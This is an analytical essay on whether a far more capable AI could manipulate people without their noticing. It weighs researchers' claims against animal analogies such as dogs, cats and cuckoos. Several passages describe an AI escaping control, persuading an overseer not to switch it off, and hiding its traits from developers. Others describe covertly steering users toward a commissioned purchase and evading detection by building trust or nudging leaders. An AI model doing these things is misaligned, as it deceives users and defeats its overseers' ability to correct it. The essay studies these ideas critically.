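# Could a far more capable AI manipulate people without their noticing? The analogies and the evidence

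## What is claimed, and what "without being noticed" means

Some researchers argue that an AI far more capable than any human could change what people believe, what they do and even whom they love, without their noticing. Nobody has built such a system, so nobody can test the claim directly. Its defenders rely on comparisons, such as pets' influence over their owners or the ease with which adults outwit small children, and on experiments with today's weaker AI systems. This evidence bears on two separate questions, how strong an influence is and whether anyone notices it. The two are easy to confuse, and a case that answers one often doesn't answer the other.

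### Who makes the claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the claim in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the usual word for a machine that outperforms humans at nearly everything. He listed six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world, including social manipulation. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, the AI could use it to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it preferred. Bostrom measured these powers relative to other agents, so what matters is how far the AI's skill exceeds that of the people it deals with. According to the summary, an AI with strong AI research skills might also build its own social skills. If so, a system that is clumsy in conversation today could still become skilled later. Nothing in Bostrom's list requires the manipulation to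 go unnoticed.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) concede that superhuman persuasion, meaning ability beyond that of the best human persuaders, may be hard to imagine. They ask readers to picture an intelligent adult who talks a child into something against the child's interests. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton makes a similar comparison with adults and toddlers. The adult's advantage could come from greater knowledge, better reasoning, more psychological skill or a willingness to ignore ethical limits. People have some defences against manipulation by other people, but a superintelligence, they write, "could plausibly discover manipulation strategies quite unlike the ones we are prepared for", as programs playing the board game Go found strategies that the best players had not foreseen. They give no example of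 such a strategy, and it is hard to see how they could, because if the claim is right, no human has thought of one yet.

Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, put the idea more bluntly in a post on X on 19 October 2026. He predicted that extremely persuasive superintelligences would "one-shot" many people, and he did not rule himself out. The slang comes from gaming, where it means defeating an opponent with a single attack. As IBTimes UK pointed out in *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026), Musk did not name a model that could do this, describe it happening to him, or offer any evidence. His post is evidence only that someone who builds such systems says he worries about them. His prediction also concerns how strongly and quickly an AI could affect people, and someone overwhelmed by a single conversation may be well aware of it.

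### Persuasion, manipulation and covert influence

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs or actions through any communication, including honest argument. Some writers use the word only for argument, and others extend it to force and threats. The definition used here falls between the two and comes from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. They divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons, and manipulation. They admit that the two are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body.

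Persuasion by a machine does not require intent. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) counts any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs as persuasion. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who talked at length with the company's language model LaMDA in 2022 and became convinced that it was sentient, though Google did not intend to persuade him of this.

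Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a weakness in how someone judges or feels, rather than by giving reasons they could assess. Influence is covert when its target does not know that it is happening, who is behind it, or what it is aimed at. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A man who sobs until his sister lends him money manipulates her openly. A woman who leaves a sound article about smoking where her husband will find it, and never mentions it, influences him covertly, but with reasons he can assess.

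Some researchers hold that manipulation must be hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a vulnerability in how that person decides. Influence is covert if the target is not conscious of it and could not easily become conscious of it by trying. This separates manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, which both usually happen in the open. People who are manipulated find out afterwards, if at all, and feel played. By this definition, a nutrition label is not manipulative, but a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly is (though perhaps justifiably), because the arrangement is meant to work outside the diner's awareness.

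Susser and colleagues suspect that people who guilt-trip openly, like the sobbing brother, are usually trying to hide what they are doing and failing. They argue that once the target knows about the influence, that knowledge becomes one more thing to consider when deciding.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, takes the opposite view, that manipulation is only sometimes hidden. He describes cases in which the target sees what is happening and gives in anyway. In one, a father who thinks New York is too dangerous repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels her trip out of guilt. In another, an expert in online marketing who is nearly thirty sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she starts to doubt her decision not to have children.

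Defenders of the hidden-influence view can always refuse to call such cases manipulation, so Klenk also asks what follows from the view. Suppose a car salesman tries to sell someone a more expensive model by appealing to their pride, and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation must be hidden, the salesman did not manipulate the buyer, and whether he manipulates anyone depends on how alert or lucky the customer is. Worse, victims who could have spotted the trick would seem to share the blame, and governments would have an excuse to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

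Klenk's own proposal defines manipulation by how the manipulator chooses a method. A manipulator chooses it because it will produce the desired behaviour, without caring whether it also shows the target any reasons for that behaviour. Klenk first called this "careless" influence. He now speaks of indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "careless" too often brought lazy people to mind, while the typical manipulator plans with great care.

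Klenk has the better case on what "manipulation" means. It would be odd if a salesman's tactic stopped being manipulation because the customer noticed it. But Susser and colleagues also claim that people who know about an influence can allow for it. That claim does not depend on their definition, and experiments can test it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people who saw a running disclosure of an AI agent's tactics and hidden aims moved 78% less towards the agent's goal than people who did not. The result gives both sides some support, since knowing helped a great deal but on average about a fifth of the shift remained.

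### What a person can fail to notice

Suppose a couple with two young children spend three weeks asking an AI assistant for help choosing between a second-hand estate car and a new small SUV. At first they lean towards the estate. The company behind the assistant earns a commission on the SUV. The assistant never lies to them, but it quotes the SUV's price by the week and the estate's repair bills by the year, and it brings up crash protection whenever they mention driving at night. They buy the SUV. What might they have missed?

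People might not know that the speaker is an AI, for example if it answered their text messages as "Dan from the showroom". Something similar happened when Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, came first in an online tournament against 21 people. Burtell and Woodside report that the organisers revealed only afterwards that Cicero was a machine. The players mistook Cicero for a person, but they all knew it was trying to win.

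The couple could just as well be right about the speaker and wrong about the aim. They know perfectly well that they are talking to software and take it to be neutral. (A machine need not wish for anything to have an aim in this sense. It is enough that its instructions or its training make it favour one outcome.)

People may also fail to notice that their own view has changed. Few people write down their opinions before a conversation, so a couple who initially preferred the estate may later say, honestly, that they had always been torn.

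People may also remember changing their minds but be mistaken about the cause. They may credit the SUV's safety rating when they were swayed by a weekly price that made the car look affordable. A person can even feel pressured without recognizing the method. One of the twelve people Smith and colleagues interviewed while designing their disclosures felt that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

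A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for the rest. A label that reads "you are talking to an AI" would show the couple that Dan from the showroom is an AI, but it would not reveal the commission, the change in their own opinion or the trick with the weekly price. When a study finds that people did or did not notice an influence, it therefore matters what the researchers asked them, and whether they asked at the time or later.

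### Being noticed by someone else

An outsider can detect an influence that its target never notices. Suppose a consumer regulator suspects the assistant of steering couples toward the SUV. Interviewing the buyers would reveal little, because they would talk about safety, and some of them would have bought the SUV anyway. So the regulator recruits 1,000 couples and randomly assigns half to use the assistant as it is and half to use a version without the commission and the steering that goes with it. The second half is the control group, which does not receive the influence under test and gives the regulator a baseline for measuring its effect. Fuel prices, advertising and changes of heart affect both halves alike, so any difference between them larger than chance would produce must come from the steering.

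If 46% of the control group and 58% of the steered couples buy the SUV, the steering accounts for 12 extra purchases in every 100 steered couples. The regulator has detected the steering, although no couple noticed anything. It still cannot tell which couples the assistant influenced, because it never sees what a particular couple would have bought without the steering.

Researchers often measure opinions instead of purchases, and each study uses its own scale. To compare them they express an effect in standard deviations, a unit that sets the size of a change against how widely people's answers normally vary. Imagine that the couples rate the SUV from 0 to 100, that the control group averages 50, and that its standard deviation is 20, which for a typical bell-shaped spread means that about two thirds of answers fall between 30 and 70. If the steered couples average 56, the effect is

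(56 − 50) / 20 = 0.3 standard deviations.

An effect of 0.3 means that the average steered couple likes the SUV more than about 62% of the control group do. The figure measures only the strength of the influence. The same effect could come from an argument that everyone recognised as an argument or from a trick that nobody noticed.

Sometimes only the target notices the manipulation. One of the parents, for example, might sense that the assistant is pushing them, close the app and tell nobody.

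### The argument in four premises

The claim about superintelligence is easier to examine as an argument with separate steps:

1. A more capable system would predict how people respond better than people do.
2. People are open to influences that they do not recognise.
3. The system would have a reason to use such influences, or some process would select it for using them.
4. Nobody else would detect the influence in time.

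An AI could manipulate people without their noticing if it could predict their responses, they were open to its influence, and it had a motive. The more serious conclusion, that nobody could correct the manipulation, also requires that outsiders fail to detect it.

The premise about prediction concerns the capability gap, meaning whether the influencer or the target is better at predicting and planning, and by how much. Cicero supports the premise, though only within a game, because it predicted what other players intended and shaped its messages accordingly. But general cleverness does not automatically bring an understanding of people. An earlier Diplomacy program learned entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than humans in a two-player version of the game. Burtell and Woodside note that it did extremely badly in the full game, without messages, against programs trained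 on human play. Its skill at the game did not include an understanding of how people play. The premise would be weaker if AI systems kept improving at science and planning while their forecasts of human reactions levelled off near those of good human judges. This might happen because reactions depend on moods, memories and accidents that no system can observe. IBTimes UK makes a similar point about Musk's prediction, noting that people differ in trust, circumstances and prior beliefs, and that he did not explain how a machine would overcome that.

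Few would deny that people are open to some influences they do not recognise. Susser and colleagues list several that behavioural economists have catalogued, including the framing of a fact, an initial number that anchors later estimates, and the pull of what others have chosen. The dispute is about how strong and lasting these influences are. If they turned out to be weak and short-lived, and people could reliably name anything strong enough to change an important decision, the premise would be true but harmless. That is less likely when someone talks with a chatbot over a long period, because, as El-Sayed and colleagues point out, it can persuade in small and sometimes unnoticeable steps. A person might miss every step and still end up far from where they began, so a ten-minute test can overstate or understate the effect.

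In the simplest case, a human supplies the motive, as the company with the commission does. Bengio and colleagues are more concerned with an AI that has goals of its own. Until robots are common and dexterous, such an AI would need people to act for it in the physical world and to keep its power and hardware running.

Influence may also grow without anyone intending it, through selection, a process that keeps and copies the variants people favour. The car assistant's developers might try twenty versions, keep the three with the most satisfied customers, vary those and repeat. If frightened parents buy quickly and leave good ratings, the versions that frighten them survive, even though no one wrote an instruction to frighten parents. Smith and colleagues cite evidence that training on people's preferences can inadvertently reward sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering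 its user ahead of accuracy. Burtell and Woodside describe a related worry that the systems that choose what people watch and read might gain by making their users' tastes more predictable, though they say it is unclear whether this happens.

Selection could equally favour honesty, if users could recognise honest systems and preferred them. That would count against the premise, as would a reliable way to build capable systems without goals of their own. Bengio and colleagues themselves propose such a system, a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and does not act on it. They seem to think engineers could leave out the motive, though their design would not stop a car company from building a different system.

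Detection can't rely on people reading every conversation, because there are far too many, and El-Sayed and colleagues give the lack of human review as a reason for caution. Bengio and colleagues raise the most direct objection to the premise, which is that some people are harder to persuade than others, so each attempt risks leaking part of the plan. They also suggest that the AI could get around this by building up trust before it asks for anything, copying the methods of spies and criminals, or waiting until someone is already hesitating between two actions and nudging them slightly toward one. The premise would fail if investigators regularly caught covert steering early, including steering designed to escape detection.

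The chances of detecting and undoing manipulation depend heavily on how many people the system tries to influence. If an assistant steers a million households toward buying a particular car, a regulator can find the pattern by comparing them with a control group, and most of the households can sell the car again. Bengio and colleagues point out that in a strongly hierarchical government or company, it is enough to influence the leaders. A single head of state has no control group, and the decision may be impossible to reverse by the time anyone investigates what influenced it.

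## Dogs and cats: winning human affection

Dogs get a great deal out of people, who house them, pay for their surgery and even buy them clothes they don't need. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen used this as a model for advanced AI in *The canine model of AGI*, a short post on the blog Marginal Revolution. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) He offered the comparison as a reason to fear advanced AI less. The biology behind it is more disputed than the popular story of "puppy dog eyes" suggests, and parts of it are less comforting than Cowen intended.

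### Cowen's argument

Cowen begins by asking who already manipulates humans with superintelligence, and answers babies and dogs, and for some people cats. He is half joking, but he means that dogs are extraordinarily good at one task, making humans fond of them.

Cowen thinks dogs became good at winning human affection because people preferred friendly dogs and helped them to breed. People put down most of the nastier ones, or at least kept them away from children. No dog had to work out a strategy. Dogs could have turned on the humans who spay them, but the dogs that cooperated left more descendants, even after the spaying. Cowen says a pit bull may be smarter than other dogs in some ways, but not at making humans love it.

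Cowen expects chatbots to follow the same path. Users will recommend the ones that please them and companies will market those, so in this sense the pleasing chatbots will reproduce. People will grow fond of them, and firms will eventually sell goods meant to please the chatbots, though he doesn't know what a chatbot would want. In the resulting symbiosis, chatbots will love people slightly too much and people will spend too much money on them.

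Cowen considers the objection that an AI might be far cleverer than an Irish setter and therefore far more dangerous. He replies that the dogs are at least ten times smarter at winning human love, so a really smart AI would learn from them. He ends by asking why people who debate AI so often assume that humans and machines can't gain from trading with each other. He imagines an outcome that is partly Darwinian and partly "Coasean", after the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that parties who can bargain easily tend to reach an arrangement that benefits both.

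Cowen's argument gives some reason to doubt that AI would try to conquer people, since a system that people love and pay for has less reason to fight them. It is much less reassuring about manipulation. If smart systems will learn from dogs how to make people love them, they may also become better at it than any dog. Cowen accepts that people would overspend, but he seems to find that tolerable.

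### What dogs do with their faces

If people selected dogs for charm, we should be able to find the traits people find charming. The best-studied candidate is a small movement of the inner eyebrow, which makes a dog's eyes look larger and so more like a baby's. It also resembles the expression people make when they are sad.

Waller, Peirce and colleagues (2013), in *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage* ("paedomorphic" means childlike in appearance), tested whether people prefer dogs that make this movement often. At four British shelters, they filmed 29 dogs of bull breeds for two minutes each while an experimenter stood at the kennel with a hand held out. They counted each dog's facial movements and recorded how many days it waited for a home. After leaving out two dogs with unusually long waits, they found that dogs that raised the inner brow more often left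 sooner. The correlation was −0.50, where −1 would mean that, of any two dogs, the one that raised its brow more often always left sooner. Their fitted curve predicts a wait of about 50 days for a dog that raises its brow five times in two minutes, 35 days for ten times and 28 days for fifteen. Dogs that wagged their tails for longer, which most people take for a sign of friendliness, waited longer.

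The evidence is weaker than the curve makes it look. The team compared a dozen traits with waiting time, and with that many comparisons, a link is fairly likely to appear by chance. A common correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.004 here. The brow result had a p-value of 0.008. Waller and colleagues say that none of their correlations remains significant after the correction. The adopters may also have been responding to apparent sadness, or to some other quality of the dogs that happened to accompany frequent eyebrow movement.

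Nobody asked the adopters why they chose their dogs. If the effect is real, they would probably have mentioned the dog's sweet nature, and only someone who compared videos of many dogs with the shelter's records could have told them that eyebrow movements had influenced their choice.

Several of the same researchers then looked for the muscle that makes this movement. For *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs* (2019), Kaminski, Waller and colleagues dissected the faces of four wolves and six dogs. The dogs had a distinct muscle for lifting the inner brow, except possibly a Siberian husky (the paper's text and table differ on which eye muscle it lacked). The wolves had only a few fibres or a small tendon there. The team also filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine captive wolves facing a stranger. The median dog raised its brow ten times in about two minutes and the median wolf twice, and only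 dogs made the most intense movements. The team concluded that people had favoured dogs with expressive brows, mostly without realising it, for so long that dogs' facial anatomy changed.

That conclusion has not held up well. Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too*, dissected ten coyotes and found that the species has a well-developed version of the muscle. Genetic tests on four of them showed no significant dog ancestry, so the coyotes probably did not get the muscle from dogs. More likely, a shared ancestor had it and grey wolves lost it. Sexton, Diogo and colleagues (2024), in *Raising an Eye at Facial Muscle Morphology in Canids*, also concluded that such muscles are not unique to dogs. De Souza-Junior, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domestication*, examined twelve road-killed animals from four wild South American species, including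 the maned wolf, and found the muscle in every one. The ancestors of those species split from the wolf and dog line nine or ten million years ago, long before dogs were domesticated.

It is also unclear whether dogs aim the expression at people. For *'Puppy Dog Eyes' Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication* (2021), Bremhorst, Mills and colleagues trained 21 dogs, nearly all Labradors, to wait at a large box for a reward, which came either from a smiling person inside the box or from a machine. The dogs raised their brows more often for the machine. In all but 6% of cases the brow moved along with the eyes, as though the dog were just looking around. Every dog faced the machine first, however, which may have affected the results. An earlier experiment by Kaminski's group, *Human attention affects facial expressions in domestic dogs* (2017), found that dogs raised their brows more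 when a person was facing them than when she had turned her back, whether or not they could see food.

There is no longer good evidence that dogs evolved a new muscle because it appealed to people. People may still favour dogs that use the muscle a lot, even if dogs only kept a muscle that wolves lost. The movement could also influence people without the dog intending it to.

### Gaze and oxytocin

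Researchers have made larger claims about eye contact and oxytocin, a hormone that plays a part in childbirth and nursing and that many biologists connect with bonding. Nagasawa, Mitsui and colleagues (2015), in *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human-dog bonds*, observed 30 owners with their dogs for half an hour and measured oxytocin in the urine of both before and after. The owners whose dogs gazed at them longest showed the largest rise, and the dogs' levels rose too. Wolves and the people who had raised them did not show this pattern. In a second experiment, the team gave dogs oxytocin. Treated females gazed at their owners for longer, and the owners' oxytocin rose although they had received none.

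The team proposed a loop in which the dog's gaze raises the owner's oxytocin, the owner becomes more affectionate, the affection raises the dog's oxytocin, and the dog gazes more. In *Dogs hijack the human bonding pathway*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, MacLean and Hare (2015) argued that dogs had tapped into a system that evolved to bond mothers and babies. They also stressed that the bond rewards both dog and owner, although "hijack" makes the owner sound like a victim. They suggested that the same bond might help explain why assistance dogs benefit people with autism or post-traumatic stress disorder.

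The comparison with wolves proved fragile. Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data in a commentary that shares the original paper's title. They pointed out that women made up 82% of the dog owners but 55% of the wolf owners. Women's oxytocin rose after time with either animal, while men's stayed level or fell slightly. The owner's sex mattered more than the animal's species, though its effect was only borderline significant. The link between gaze and oxytocin did not differ significantly between dogs and wolves, but the study had only 11 wolves. They estimated by simulation that a study like this would need 44 wolves and 44 dogs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference.

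Fiset and Plourde (2015), in another commentary of the same title, suggested that the loop may be learned. All the dogs were adults, so each could have learned from experience that gazing at its owner brings rewards. Fiset and Plourde were also astonished that at least one member of the research team took part with his own two dogs, since someone who knows the hypothesis may gaze at his dog a little longer.

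Later results are mixed. Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship*, asked 20 women to spend fifteen minutes stroking and talking to their own dog, and on other days a dog they knew slightly or a furry toy. Overall, oxytocin did not rise in the women or the dogs, and whom or what the women stroked made no difference. Nagasawa, Ogawa and colleagues (2017), in *Intranasal Oxytocin Treatment Increases Eye-Gaze Behavior toward the Owner*, found that intranasal oxytocin also made dogs of ancient Japanese breeds gaze more at their owners. An editorial, *Oxytocin and Social Behaviour in Dogs and Other (Self-)Domesticated Species* (2019), counts this as a conceptual replication, though the study came from the laboratory that made the original claim. The editorial also warns that the published literature seems to be biased towards positive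 results.

People bond with dogs, but researchers still don't agree on how dogs bring this about, despite years of studies using urine samples and dissections. If specialists can't agree, ordinary owners can hardly be expected to know. There may also be no special method, and perhaps people love dogs mainly because they are good company.

### The cat that wants its breakfast

The evidence for a concealed ingredient is better in cats. For *The cry embedded within the purr* (McComb et al., 2009), owners recorded ten cats purring both for food and in other situations. Fifty people heard the recordings at the same volume and judged the food purrs more urgent and less pleasant. Even people who had never owned a cat tended to hear the difference.

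The food purr contains a high-pitched component on top of the usual low rumble. *Feline Cognition and the Role of Nutrition* (2024), a review of research on cats, notes that this component's frequency is similar to that of a baby's cry. When McComb's team removed only that component, listeners found the purr less urgent, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the team measured how people rated the sounds, not how much food the cats got. The resemblance to a baby's cry also doesn't prove that cats evolved to imitate babies.

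An owner woken by a purring cat knows that it is influencing her and that it wants breakfast, but not that part of the purr is pitched like a crying infant. People are not very good at interpreting cats in general. In *What's in a Meow?* (2020), adults listened to meows from cats that were waiting for food, being brushed or shut away alone, and had only a limited ability to tell the three situations apart.

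Cats rarely meow at each other but often meow at people, especially for food or attention, according to *Meows encode less individual information than purrs* (2025). *The Contextual Cat*, a study of cats in Anglo-Saxon England, cites research showing that the meows of domestic cats differ from those of wildcats and sound more pleasant to people. It also says that a pet cat seems to try out different meows on its owner and learn which ones work, so that each household ends up with a private language. An animal can therefore become good at influencing people through learning as well as breeding. By repeating whatever got a response, a cat can adapt to a particular person within its own lifetime, without understanding why that person responds.

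### Why the target keeps responding

Biologists once tended to see animal signals as a way to share information for everyone's benefit. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in *Animal Signals: Information or Manipulation?* (1978) that a signal evolves because it gets another animal to do something that benefits the signaller, whether or not the other animal gains. A male cricket's song, for example, brings a female to him so that he doesn't have to move. We might expect animals to evolve resistance to signals that exploit them.

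A second chapter, *Animal Signals: Mind-Reading and Manipulation* (Krebs and Dawkins, 1984), gave the receiver of a signal a larger role. "Mind-reading" here means predicting what another animal will do from small clues. This ability makes an animal open to manipulation. A dog bares its teeth before it bites, so other dogs do well to back off when they see teeth. But once they back off reliably, a dog can drive them away by baring its teeth with no intention of biting.

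Krebs and Dawkins argued that the way a signal evolves depends on whether the two animals' interests conflict. If they do, receivers that respond to the signal lose out, and their descendants become harder to influence. Signallers then have to be louder, more repetitive and more exaggerated, much like advertisers trying to reach jaded customers. If both animals gain, receivers benefit from paying attention and have no reason to resist, so the signal can become quiet and take little energy. Krebs and Dawkins called these quiet signals "conspiratorial whispers".

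Resistance can fail to evolve even when the receiver loses badly. The common cuckoo lays an egg in the nest of a smaller bird such as a reed warbler. Soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick pushes the warblers' eggs or young out of the nest. The foster parents keep feeding it until it is several times their size. Reed warblers do defend themselves earlier, often throwing out eggs that look wrong, but they accept a chick that looks nothing like their own. Part of the explanation is the chick's begging call, which Nick Davies and colleagues showed in 1998 is so rapid that one cuckoo chick sounds like a whole brood of hungry warblers.

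In 1993 the biologist Arnon Lotem suggested why the parents don't learn to recognise their own chicks. If a warbler learned what its chicks look like from its first brood, and that brood happened to be a cuckoo, it would reject its own young for the rest of its life. Feeding whatever begs in the nest may work better on average than trying to tell chicks apart. Some hosts do manage to reject cuckoo chicks. Naomi Langmore and colleagues reported in 2003 that superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandon about four in ten of the nests in which a bronze-cuckoo chick has hatched.

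The warbler can see the cuckoo chick all day, but it can't ignore the begging without also neglecting its own chicks. People are in a similar position with babyish faces, attentive looks and kind words. Someone immune to all of them would be safe from the charms of dogs and software, but would also make a poor parent and friend. Human genes will not change quickly enough to help against AI, so any resistance has to come from learning, custom or law, which usually begin with somebody noticing a harm.

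### Who domesticated whom

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Sapiens* that wheat domesticated humans. Some ten thousand years ago it was a wild grass confined to part of the Middle East, and it now covers more than two million square kilometres. To grow it, people cleared stones, carried water and pulled weeds from dawn to dusk, and on Harari's account most of them ate worse than their foraging ancestors had. Since wheat has no brain, the example suggests that something can reorganise human life without any intelligence. It is therefore no evidence of what greater intelligence would add.

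The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think that this way of talking explains little when people do the selecting. In *The Selfish Machine?* they concede that one could describe the genes of cocker spaniels as cleverly tricking breeders into copying them, but the breeders' preference for floppy ears is enough to explain why they bred for them.

Boudry and Friederich see AI as the domesticated species. They are answering Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that competition between companies will breed selfish, power-hungry AI systems much as natural selection bred selfish animals. They reply that a species is domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and that a domesticated species takes on whatever traits its breeders want. Many dog breeds are meek because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them breeding. House cats are only partly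 domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems thoroughly domesticated because people decide which ones to build and release. GPT-4, they note, did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself in the wild. They add that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since some people breed dogs to fight and an army might breed AI to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be gravely dangerous if they escaped human control and competed to copy themselves, which they call "going feral".

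This is a good answer to the fear that the market will produce AIs that dominate us, but a poor one to the fear that it will produce AIs that charm us, because people who select for lovable animals get animals that are good at being loved. Boudry and Friederich note that a product may beat its rivals by satisfying customers "or just manipulating consumers into buying". *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a popular version of the argument, uses aviation to show that fierce competition can make a technology safer, since passengers avoid airlines that crash. But passengers hear about plane crashes, whereas a chatbot that slowly gets its users to pay more and rely on it more may keep its good ratings, like the car assistant that frightened parents.

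People can also control breeding without knowing what they are breeding for. Boudry and Friederich recount Darwin's distinction between methodical selection, in which a breeder has a goal, and unconscious selection, in which people simply keep the animals they like best. *What Is Written on a Dog's Face?* (2023) recorded 103 companion dogs and found that people judged the expressiveness of plain-faced dogs more accurately than that of dogs with elaborate markings. The paper suggests that humans may have unwittingly favoured certain faces because they were easy to read.

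### How far a chatbot resembles a dog

A dog owner may well say that her dog is in charge at home. She knows that the dog influences her and roughly what it wants, but not how the influence works or, perhaps, how much it adds up to over a year. Dogs are therefore weak evidence that an AI could change what people love without their noticing, and better evidence that noticing may not help. People who know exactly why a dog is staring at them during dinner still give it food, which fits Klenk's view that an influence can work on someone who sees it happening.

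The analogy also reverses the capability gap. Dogs win people's affection even though people are far better at predicting and planning. This shows that a strong hold on human feelings doesn't require a superior intellect, but it can't show how much stronger the hold would be with one. A dog can't work out that its owner has been lonely since her divorce and choose its moment accordingly, or recommend a pension fund or a political candidate. Its owner's love brings it only food, warmth and a place on the sofa. A system that can talk could use the same affection to change what its owner believes, buys or does for somebody else, which Cowen's symbiosis doesn't account for.

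Dogs and people have also had a long time to adapt to each other. Kaminski and colleagues date the domestication of dogs to more than 33,000 years ago. MacLean and Hare note that even puppies follow a pointing finger to hidden food, whereas wolves need extensive contact with people first. A software company can change a chatbot in weeks. Boudry and Friederich argue that engineers can make large leaps and copy features from one line of systems to another, which they consider a reason to doubt that AI will evolve as wild animals do. The speed of these changes also gives people far less time to learn which systems to keep away from children.

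Cowen's strongest point is that both sides gained. Dogs got food and protection, and people got guards, hunting partners and company. But the arrangement stayed good partly because people could always stop feeding a dog that bit them or refuse to breed from it. A bad-tempered dog doesn't know that the breeder is choosing, so it doesn't hide its temper. An AI might be able to hide its bad traits. Boudry and Friederich consider a system that understands which traits its makers select for and pretends to have them. They agree that a selfish system would do this, but object that the argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, whose subject is where selfishness comes from, but it doesn't help if the motive has another source, such as a company that earns a commission.

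## Babies and parents, adults and toddlers

Since August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton has made two comparisons that are easy to mix up. The first is that a baby controls its mother, although she is far more intelligent. The second is that an AI could manipulate adults as easily as adults manipulate small children. Only the second supports the claim that a far more capable AI could manipulate people, because in it the more intelligent party is in control. Hinton uses the first to suggest how people might live safely alongside such an AI.

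### Hinton's two comparisons

Hinton was already warning in 2023 that AI systems "will be able to manipulate people". He told the television programme *60 Minutes* that they would have learned how from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli (Hogg, 2023, *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*).

Hinton introduced the comparison with small children at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas on 12 August 2025. He asked his audience to imagine that they were in charge of a playground of three-year-olds and also worked for them. If the children were smarter, he said, it "wouldn't be very hard for them to get around you", according to Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans*. The roles switch halfway through, but he seems to mean that an AI employee could outwit us as easily as we could outwit three-year-old employers. The better-known version, in which an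 adult bribes a three-year-old with candy, is a paraphrase by the reporter, Egan, in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*.

At the same event, Hinton said that the only model he knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He concluded that developers should give AI "maternal instincts".

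Hinton has repeated the comparison with mothers many times. In an interview that Zhao (2025) published on 30 December as *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he said that a mother "can't bear the sound of the baby crying". BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes him as saying in Toronto in 2026, "We need to think of AIs as our mothers and us as the babies." Back at Ai4 on 5 August 2026, he wanted to make AI systems "care about us more than they care about themselves", as Egan (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI*. On 20 October, he said at a science festival in Tenerife that a baby's crying can determine what its mother does, according to Magdaleno's (2026) Spanish report, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*.

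In Toronto in November 2026, he returned to the comparison with an adult and a child, saying that expecting people to supervise a much more intelligent system is like "asking a five-year-old child to supervise an extremely tough adult". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) also quotes him as saying that there are "not many examples in nature" of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. That is more accurate than "only one", since a begging dog or a cuckoo chick would also count.

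Hinton mostly worries about how strong the influence would be, and says less about whether anyone would notice it. He told Zhao that an AI could persuade the person in charge not to switch it off by explaining that the electricity would fail and people would starve. That person would know that the AI was talking to them and trying to stay on, and its explanation might even be true.

### How babies get adults to act

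In 1943 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that adults instinctively want to look after small creatures with certain features, including a large head, a high forehead, big eyes set low in the face, round cheeks and short, thick limbs. He called this set of features *Kindchenschema*, or "baby schema".

Melanie Glocker and colleagues tested the idea in 2009 by altering photographs of babies. They made two versions of each baby, one with a rounder face, a higher forehead and bigger eyes, and one with the opposite features. Their 122 student volunteers found the rounder versions cuter and felt more inclined to take care of them. Because both versions showed the same baby, the proportions must have made the difference. In a companion study, Glocker's team scanned the brains of 16 women without children, and the rounder faces produced more activity in a region associated with reward.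 Neither experiment measured how well anyone looks after a real baby. Judith Langlois and colleagues came closer in 1995, when they observed mothers with their newborns and found that the mothers of prettier babies were more affectionate and playful, though these mothers may have differed in other ways too.

A mother knows she finds her baby adorable, but she probably doesn't know how much the height of its forehead contributes to that feeling.

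Crying is much harder to miss. Dieter Wolke and colleagues combined studies from several countries in 2017 and found that babies fuss or cry for about two hours a day in their first six weeks and a little over one hour by weeks ten to twelve. In another 2017 study, Marc Bornstein and colleagues watched 684 mothers in 11 countries and found that they typically responded to crying by picking the baby up and talking to it.

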